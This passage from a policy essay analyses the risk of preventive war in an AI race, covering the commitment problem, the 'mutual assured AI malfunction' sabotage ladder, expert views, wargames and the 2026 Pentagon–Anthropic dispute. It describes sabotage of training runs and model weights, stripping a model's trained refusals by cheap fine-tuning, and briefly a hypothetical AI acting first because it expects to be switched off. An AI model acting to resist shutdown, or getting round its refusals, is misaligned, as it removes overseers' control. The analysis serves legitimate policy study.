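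These percentages depend heavily on the values he allowed and are not forecasts. He drew β and ρ evenly from between 0 and 1 because there is no evidence of their size. If both gaps shrink at 0.2 a year, about five out of six random pairs from that range make the lead grow, so the high proportion of runs in which the leader pulls away largely reflects the choice of range. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that companies can use it reliably. It still shows that a lead can become permanent without runaway self-improvement, which many earlier arguments had treated as necessary.

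Shortages could slow the leading state down. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list chips, electricity, water and skilled staff as limits on what a country can get from AI. Even a country with plenty of chips needs enough electricity to run them, and building a power station takes longer than filling a data centre with chips.

Growth is also too slow to explain why a state would be tempted to act within months. Sytsma's largest gaps take up to 20 years to develop, and the transition period may be long over by then. And if Fearon is right, even a state 100 times richer than North Korea can't safely invade it, and the United States is already far richer than that.

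### How long a lead lasts

A cyber campaign might take months, new drone production a year or two, and a worldwide network of submarine sensors probably much longer. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A lead of that length would be far too short to prepare a disarming strike. The leading American companies have often been less than seven months apart, but a rival American firm's success doesn't shorten the country's lead over China.

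Public models may misrepresent the true lead, since a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. If the leader keeps its best model secret for eight months and the follower releases its own after two, a public gap of seven months means a true gap of 13. If the follower is more secretive, the true gap is smaller than the public one. The more useful a model is for spying or war, the stronger the reason to keep it secret, so public comparisons may become less reliable just as governments start to depend on them.

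Secrecy can also lengthen the lead. Competitors learn from released models by studying their behaviour and training on their answers, and anyone can download and modify an open model. Competitors can do none of this with a secret model unless they steal it. Even a rival that builds an equally good model may have too few chips to run as many copies.

### Whether the transition period has begun

Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI in programming may be an early stage of AI improving itself. The best evidence on this comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its models do. It estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic's models made these ratings, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

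Anthropic has also reported in a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) that it found no sustained doubling of its research speed. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed this way. AI may also speed up the tasks that people still lead, but waiting for chips and long experiments slows the whole process.

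By contrast, the estimates Sytsma uses for a self-reinforcing lead assume that automated research makes software progress three to six times faster. The share of work jumped from 1 to 26 percent in six months, so a government can't assume it has years before research speeds up that much. But as of October 2026 there was no public evidence of such a speedup.

The transition period may have begun in programming and parts of mathematics but not yet in laboratories, factories or armies. A state could therefore gain a usable advantage in cyber attack well before any system met a definition of general AI. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, thinks that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than the arrival of general AI, because governments are most likely to misjudge one another while they are uncertain.

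## How rival states might respond, 2025–2026

A government that seized early general AI could end up at war even if it never meant to attack anyone. Its rivals would have to act on what it might do later, and their best chance of stopping it would come before the technology had changed the balance of power. Seizure might also remove a reason for rivals to wait. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use general AI built by an American company. They could hardly keep doubting it after the Pentagon had taken over the company.

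### The commitment problem

James Fearon set out the underlying logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote his sceptical chapter on AI. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because of a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. Its rival fights if it values a war now more than the largest concession it can get today plus whatever its weaker position will bring later.

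Suppose a leader and a rival are disputing territory, trade terms and influence worth 100 in all, 10 of it this year and 90 in later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would rather divide the 100 equally. But next year the leader's AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent. A war over the remaining 90 would then be worth 9 − 10 = −1 to the rival, so it would accept nothing rather than fight. The rival therefore attacks now, because war is worth 40 to it and it can count on only 10 by waiting, even if the leader hands over everything in dispute this year.

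A generous promise from the leader doesn't help. To match the rival's 40, the leader would have to leave the rival at least 30 of the later 90 and keep no more than 60. But once the leader is strong, it can expect 81 − 10 = 71 from a war, so the rival has no reason to believe the promise. The rival fears what the leader will be able to do, even if the leader has no plan to attack anyone.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown. If the rival's chance of winning fell only from 50 to 45 percent, a later war would still be worth 40.5 − 10 = 30.5 to it. With the 10 it could get this year, waiting would be worth 40.5, slightly more than fighting now, so a concession this year would keep the peace. In this respect, a transition of many years would be safer than one of a few months.

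Now suppose both countries have nuclear weapons and a war would do 500 in damage to each, five times the value of everything in dispute. Fighting now is worth 50 − 500 = −450 to the rival, and waiting is worth 10 even if it expects to lose everything next year, so it waits. With these figures, war stops being worthwhile once the damage to the rival exceeds 40. If the rival's missiles still work next year, the leader can't safely attack it then either, and the rival's bargaining position doesn't collapse. AI that could disarm the rival would remove this protection, but it would not reduce the damage the rival would suffer by attacking today.

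In the example, total defeat is valued at zero, but some governments would consider it far worse. Suppose the rival values being conquered at −1,000 and is certain that it will happen, so waiting is worth 10 − 1,000 = −990. A nuclear war now, with its damage valued at −500, gives the rival even chances of winning the 100 and being conquered. That is worth 50 − 500 − 500 = −950, slightly better than waiting. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance of being conquered later, waiting is worth 10 − 500 = −490, and it holds back. Doubt about whether AI will deliver a decisive advantage is therefore a strong reason to wait.

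However, the losses that deter a rival from war do not deter it from a limited attack such as sabotage. Suppose that defeat is again worth zero, that the rival has an even chance of sabotaging the leader's AI, and that success would preserve the present balance, including the rival's half of the 100. If nobody escalates, sabotage is worth 30 on average, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The rival would accept a risk of up to about 4 percent that the sabotage ended in nuclear war. Ten attempts at that level of risk would carry a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

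Rendall and colleagues mention that general AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would remove the cause of the problem. But each government would have to trust the machine that enforced those commitments, and during the transition the leading state would probably own the best machines.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes that the threat of sabotage might help the great powers avoid war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a ruinous one in return.

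Their argument starts with a state watching a rival race towards superhuman AI. The rival may lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Either outcome threatens the watching state's survival, so it will try to disable the project before it is finished.

The paper arranges a rival state's options as a ladder, starting with espionage against a developer's staff, devices and buildings. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that one previously unknown flaw in the iPhone, or in the office messaging program Slack, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, could tamper with training data or model weights, and hackers could make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without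 interference, so the victims might blame bad luck.

To escalate further, a state could delete code or openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power stations that supply it. The next step would be physical strikes on data centres and power plants. The most extreme options are attacking many data centres at once or threatening assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

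The leading state could try to protect its project by building the data centre underground. According to the paper, this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the project's total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the site, and they could hardly enlarge it if the next system needed ten times as many chips. Saboteurs could strike during the years of construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach the finished site, and a rival could threaten some other target instead.

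The paper concludes that a state seeking an AI monopoly must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this should deter it. The paper claims this situation already exists between the AI powers and requires no treaty as long as everyone understands it. It rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI for the same reason. The project would be a desert compound visible to satellites, and a large share of its researchers would be Chinese nationals. Even if the project outpaced China, escaped sabotage and kept control of its AI, it might not produce a decisive weapon, and Beijing would still treat the attempt as a severe escalation.

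Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an imperfect parallel to nuclear deterrence, because a country whose AI project is sabotaged loses money and time rather than its cities, and it can try again. A government that thought the prize large enough might accept that risk. MAIM also suits the transition period less well than the years before it. Sabotaging a training run can prevent a system from existing, but a state that already has early general AI can store copies in many places. Its rivals could then slow it down only by attacking the computers that run the system or the work on its successor.

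### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

Sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can tell roughly how far it has got. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps points out that progress lies in data, private code and computer clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies first on spying and then on inspection. A state that can threaten sabotage has the leverage to demand access. An AI inspector could then read a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was building something destabilising, so that no human inspector would learn any secrets. The paper calls this idea speculative.

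Inspections may be unable to separate dangerous AI projects from harmless ones. In their chapter for the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike and so widespread that effective inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. MAIM depends on telling dangerous projects from harmless ones, since its proponents want states to spare data centres that merely serve consumers.

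Even with good information, a state would need to know when to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the most dangerous activity as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. But companies may automate research gradually, first a quarter of it, then half, then nearly all, so a rival would see no obvious moment to attack. If it waited for full automation, it might have only weeks left to act.

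The paper's remedy is for the powers to agree in advance on what each rung of the ladder means, so that neither side misreads the other. Mueller warns that an opponent can safely come right up to an explicit red line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away, and that leaders dislike binding themselves. In the past decade, American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the collection, sees a critical difference between threatening a state that has broken a well-defined safety standard and striking one out of general fear. No such standard existed when he wrote, so a state that sabotaged a rival's project would have been acting out of general fear.

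Dispersal is another problem, because the paper's case against fortification concerns a single enormous site. Mueller thinks the American AI industry is already so large and varied that it is hard to attack effectively, and that crippling it physically would take far more than a few small attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that satellites can find undeclared data centres and that a saboteur has to ruin only one project. That is a fair answer while the best systems need vast numbers of chips in a few places. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superhuman AI on widely available hardware, and there might then be too many targets to attack. The MAIM paper does not claim that its stalemate will last for decades.

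The threat of mutual sabotage would not restrain both sides equally. Mueller remarks that a state losing the race might gladly accept a round of attacks that set back both AI programmes, since the leader would lose more. This is roughly what MAIM's proponents want when the leader is seeking a monopoly, but the trailing state would have the same reason to attack a leader that isn't.

Covert sabotage is attractive because the victim may never notice it and so would not retaliate. But *Superintelligence Strategy* says that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and a victim that mistakes an attack for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. If the victim does discover the attack, it may not know who was responsible or how much else the intruder has touched. A program in a data centre's power supply could look like preparation for a wider war.

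To limit the danger, the paper proposes that states develop cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The last measure is modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences. Mueller instead wants the United States to reduce the weaknesses that invite attack, and he notes that a country cannot maximise both the protection that deters its rivals and the vulnerability that reassures them. He adds that it would be hard to keep American AI deliberately vulnerable because it is spread across several private firms with much duplicated equipment.

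These objections apply to only part of the theory. States probably would try to sabotage a rival's bid for monopoly, since the easier methods are much like what intelligence services already do. The critics question whether the leading state would expect the sabotage to work and therefore give up. If it doubts that the sabotage would work and carries on, the result is a series of attacks rather than a stalemate.

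### Who expects a preventive attack

The RAND collection, published in September 2025, is a good guide to expert disagreement because its contributors answered similar questions from different starting points. Brundage, the most worried of them, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that a state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. The superpowers had many years to develop the ideas, contacts and habits that eventually steadied the Cold War, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

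He also describes a "flash war" that neither government chooses. Automated systems on both sides react to one another at machine speed, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010, and do serious harm before anyone can intervene. Hotlines might be too slow to stop it. This danger arises when armed forces have automated their responses for fear of being slower than the enemy, even without a commitment problem or a decisive advantage.

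Kreps also thinks war is possible, but she blames uncertainty more than speed. She builds on political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and striking sooner can become rational. She expects full general AI to be 15 to 30 years away, with partial versions arriving earlier, which would leave a long period in which states were unsure of each other's capabilities. She therefore prefers rapid progress that rivals can observe. Once general AI arrives, governments could use it to simulate crises and predict how an opponent would react.

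Kreps's remedy deals with wars that begin in misjudgement, but in the example above the rival attacks because it correctly foresees a large, rapid shift in power. Faster progress would therefore make matters worse. Openness would help only if it showed that the shift was smaller than the rival feared. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't, and that a government counting on a temporary lead has reason to stay secret.

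Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AI race to war, though he doesn't call it likely. For it to happen, the race must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail to hold them back. He thinks that large attacks will remain the easiest to deter because their consequences are plain, and that limited or deniable ones will be harder to deter. Whether AI could disarm a rival matters less to him than whether leaders believe it could. He would like the American government to avoid exaggerating the military promise of general AI, but observes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

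China might not want to attack. It could let the Americans build general AI first, copy the results through espionage, and try to use the technology better. Sabotage would then damage the research it hoped to steal. Mueller also raises the possibility that the first state to build general AI would attack its competitors' programmes to keep them from catching up. Rivals of a government with a nine-month lead would know that such an attack was its most direct way to stay ahead.

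Vaynman and Volpe mostly assume that this scenario won't arise. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any of them to remake the international order, and they expect commercial publicity to make breakthroughs fairly visible. They also think uncertainty about the size and duration of any temporary lead would give governments less reason for dramatic action. Kreps thinks the same kind of uncertainty makes states more likely to lash out. Both effects are plausible, depending on which government is uncertain and about what. A government that doubts its own lead may hesitate to exploit it, while one that can't rule out a rival's lead may fear the worst.

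Fearon denies that AI would shift the balance of power so far. If nuclear deterrence survives, a nuclear state that is behind in AI will be nearly as safe next year as it is today, and the commitment problem between nuclear powers largely disappears, so he sees no case for striking a rival's AI programme. He adds that if general AI could overcome every defence, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Governments that do not accept his argument about deterrence may still feel threatened by a rival's lead.

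### The triple risk

By October 2026, preventive attack had become one part of a wider argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published that month, Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to general AI faces three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both to fear and to doubt that a rival would go to war over AI. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. But cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over what looks like harmless research. They think this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States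 risked nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than superhuman AI might bring.

A war could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race would add to the existing tension over the island. A weaker nuclear state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, for fear that its leaders would be too slow or already dead. One precedent is the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike after an attack on the leadership.

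Reducing one of the three dangers can increase another. Developing AI quickly lowers a country's risk of falling behind, but it gives rivals more reason to attack and leaves less time for safety research. Officials who dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Rendall and colleagues also apply the security dilemma to relations between people and AI. People might fear that an AI was about to gain power over them, and the AI might expect them to switch it off, so each could have reason to act first even if both would rather cooperate.

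Some writers doubt that China is racing to superhuman AI at all. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked actors had almost entirely constructed and promoted that story. Beijing's public behaviour is limited evidence of what it may be doing in secret. But if he is right, an American government that seized its companies' AI to win the race might start it, because China could feel forced to respond.

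### Evidence from strategy games

Nobody has observed a state deciding whether to attack a rival's general AI, so researchers have studied the decision through role-playing games. The best-known is Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of Cambridge University developed with colleagues. Players act as governments and AI companies and choose research and policies, and facilitators tell them the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games over four years. In these games, races were destabilising, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong incentives to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these tended to come under strain. Weak computer security and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

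The review draws on the experience of facilitators, who helped decide what happened in the games, rather than on a controlled comparison. A more serious problem is that the designers have to settle in advance questions that experts dispute. Players will fear advanced AI if the rules let it overcome a nuclear deterrent, and fear it much less if the rules follow Fearon's view. People who give up a day to such a game may also worry about AI more than the average minister does, and their gambles have no real consequences. The games are more useful for showing how mistrust builds between people who begin with reasonable intentions than for estimating how often it would lead to war.

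*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis game about cyberattacks on nuclear forces, with 580 players. Some teams learned that they had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable. Teams that feared they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but the fear encouraged some to automate launch decisions or delegate them to subordinates. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that trusted their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

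The game involved no AI, and players in a fictional crisis may be bolder than real leaders. Still, the result casts some doubt on the expectation that the frightened side will strike first. It suggests that the state with the new capability deserves at least as much attention, particularly if its own AI is advising it that an attack will work.

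## The United States government and the AI companies, 2026

In 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to make the AI company Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department barred Claude from defence work. This dispute is the one real case a rival can study to guess what an American government would do with early general AI. Nobody involved claimed that Claude could give the United States a decisive advantage over other countries, but the government still went to unusual lengths to control the terms on which it used the model.

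### The quarrel over terms of use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the August judgment in one of its two lawsuits (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the armed forces allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and kill people without a human decision.

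That autumn the department began negotiating to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

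The department denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The department mainly objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception.

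A military operation made the mistrust worse. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and the government did not dispute that he had said so.

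On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the government. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats make little sense together, because declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling the company to provide it implies that the government can't do without it.

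Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

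The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging measure. Read literally, it would have covered Amazon and Google, which have military contracts and supply Anthropic with much of its computing power. A government able to enforce such a ban could cripple an AI company without seizing its property.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". No agreement followed, and the government never invoked the Defense Production Act. The department had an alternative supplier in OpenAI, which announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic.

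The dispute shows a drawback of buying military AI from more than one supplier, as Davidson and colleagues recommended. When several companies sell similar systems, a government can punish one that refuses its terms and buy from another. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, it could have bargained harder, but the armed forces would have depended on a single company.

### Two courts and two statutes

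The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Both laws let the government keep a supplier's products out of certain systems and contracts, but neither lets it take over the supplier.

The California case concerned section 3252 of the military code, which Congress enacted to protect defence computer systems from attack. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

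Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic and gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the government had deployed it. Officials then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

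Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. The private negotiations had remained polite, and no official had recorded a supply-chain concern before the argument reached the press. The government had also kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model with strong cyber abilities. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it.

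The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), whose definition of supply chain risk covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the order under that law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who contrasted financial harm to one company with judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

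On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the order by two votes to one. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but considered its motives irrelevant. The majority counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating the product. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

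The courts also read some of the same evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had helped resolve the problem. The D.C. Circuit attributed the order to the failed contract negotiations and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. On either account, a disagreement over two contract terms led to a national security order within a week of Hegseth's ultimatum.

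The best argument for the government is that an army needs to know what its equipment will do. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another vendor, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch, but it does not explain why the government tried to stop thousands of contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

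The D.C. Circuit's interpretation could reach far beyond Anthropic. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The ruling also weakens one of the safeguards against AI-assisted coups. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse certain orders, but the department may be able to exclude a model because of that training.

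Each side has won something. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, and it told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the California injunction still blocks the wider ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request appeared to be still pending at the start of December 2026.

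### What the government could compel

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, dates from 1950. Its main provision lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include directing scarce chips or data-centre capacity to a favoured laboratory. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to require reports on the largest AI training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

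The Act is much less useful for changing what a company sells. The regulations for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms. If the department had demanded a model retrained to remove Claude's refusals, Anthropic could have said that it did not sell one. The government could reply that the Act gives the president broad discretion over what national defence requires, and that officials can rewrite the regulations. No court has decided whether a developer must supply an AI model on terms it rejects.

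The Act also does not allow the government to confiscate the company. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

Declaring an emergency also doesn't give a president a general power to seize property. It activates only the powers that Congress has written into other laws. One of these, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests. The president would have strong powers under it to act against a foreign investor in an AI company, but it would be a weak legal basis for taking the company itself.

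When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, he relied on his general authority as president, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. He could instead have used the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still allows the president to order articles or materials for the armed forces and seize the plant if the owner refuses to supply them. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a trained model as an article or a data centre as a plant.

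Anthropic compared Trump's order with Truman's, but Lin rejected that part of its case, finding that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to tell agencies to stop buying from it. She ruled against the government mainly because of its reasons and procedures. A president therefore has much more freedom over what the government buys than over who owns a factory.

The government could use export controls to restrict a developer, but they would not give it the developer's model. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.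 American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so strict limits on sharing technology with them could slow the work the government wanted to protect.

The government has weaker secrecy powers over AI than it had over the atomic bomb. It can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, but AI has no equivalent of the "restricted data" category for nuclear knowledge. A 1951 law lets it impose secrecy orders on patent applications, but a company can avoid these by not applying for a patent. The government can impose secrecy most easily by contract, because a laboratory that agrees to do classified work must follow the rules that come with it.

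### Taking the model and losing the staff

If a president found or obtained a power to seize a model, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so the rule probably covers model weights. Compensation for a whole company would be enormous. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The Romanian newspaper gives two conflicting figures for the company's total value, but both are well above a trillion dollars, which is more than a year of American military spending.

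Even so, having to pay compensation might not prevent a seizure. Courts seldom block the government from taking property when the owner can sue for payment afterwards, and such a case could last for years. A government that expected a nine-month lead might be willing to leave the payment to a later administration.

The government would not need a raid to get the weights. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department or its contractors, who ran it on systems the company could not reach. The contract banned surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the ban. The department therefore already had working access to the model during the dispute, and it was demanding permission to use it without those limits.

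Claude's trained refusals are a different kind of obstacle because they stay with the model whoever runs it, but a state that controlled the weights might be able to remove them. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model with less than $200 worth of computing. A newer model might be harder to change, but a government would have far more money and expertise.

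People are much harder to seize. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A government could offer researchers high salaries or threaten to prosecute anyone who disclosed secrets, but it could not make them invent the next model.

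According to evidence in the California case, a deployed Claude model does not learn or change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Suppose a government seized a model seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, roughly the average gap that Epoch AI estimated, and the company's researchers all resigned. If nobody improved the model and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, the lead would disappear in seven months. The resignations would therefore give the government a reason to use the model quickly.

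The number of researchers who would leave is uncertain. Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Signing a brief is much easier than giving up a salary and shares, so these filings are better evidence of disagreement within the industry than of willingness to resign.

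Replacing the model took time too, even though another American company was ready to supply a substitute from the first day. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and the September deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work came about seven months after Trump's order. A government that seized one laboratory's system might take at least as long to adapt it to hundreds of military tasks.

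### Public ownership, the accord and the new force

The dispute strengthened arguments on both sides of the debate over nationalising AI companies. Supporters of public ownership can point out that a private company's unelected managers were trying to decide which lawful military operations its product would support. Opponents can answer that the officials who would run a nationalised laboratory had just tried to ruin a company that criticised them. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has long argued that government control slows innovation. The more important objection, given the danger of domination, is that a nationalised laboratory could not refuse the government as Anthropic did.

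In 2025 the Trump administration took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel, and press reports in 2026 described talks on a government shareholding in OpenAI. The government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board in most cases, whereas the golden share lets the president veto certain decisions at U.S. Steel, such as moving its headquarters. At an AI company, a small holding without special rights would give the government less influence over a model than a large military contract does, but a veto over releases would be a step towards the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke predicted.

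On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Because the accord covers how the companies supervise themselves, it does little to help the government take their models.

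The accord could still make later intervention easier. If auditors found that a company was failing to control its systems, officials would have a stronger public case for stepping in. But they would need legal powers to do so, which a voluntary promise does not give them.

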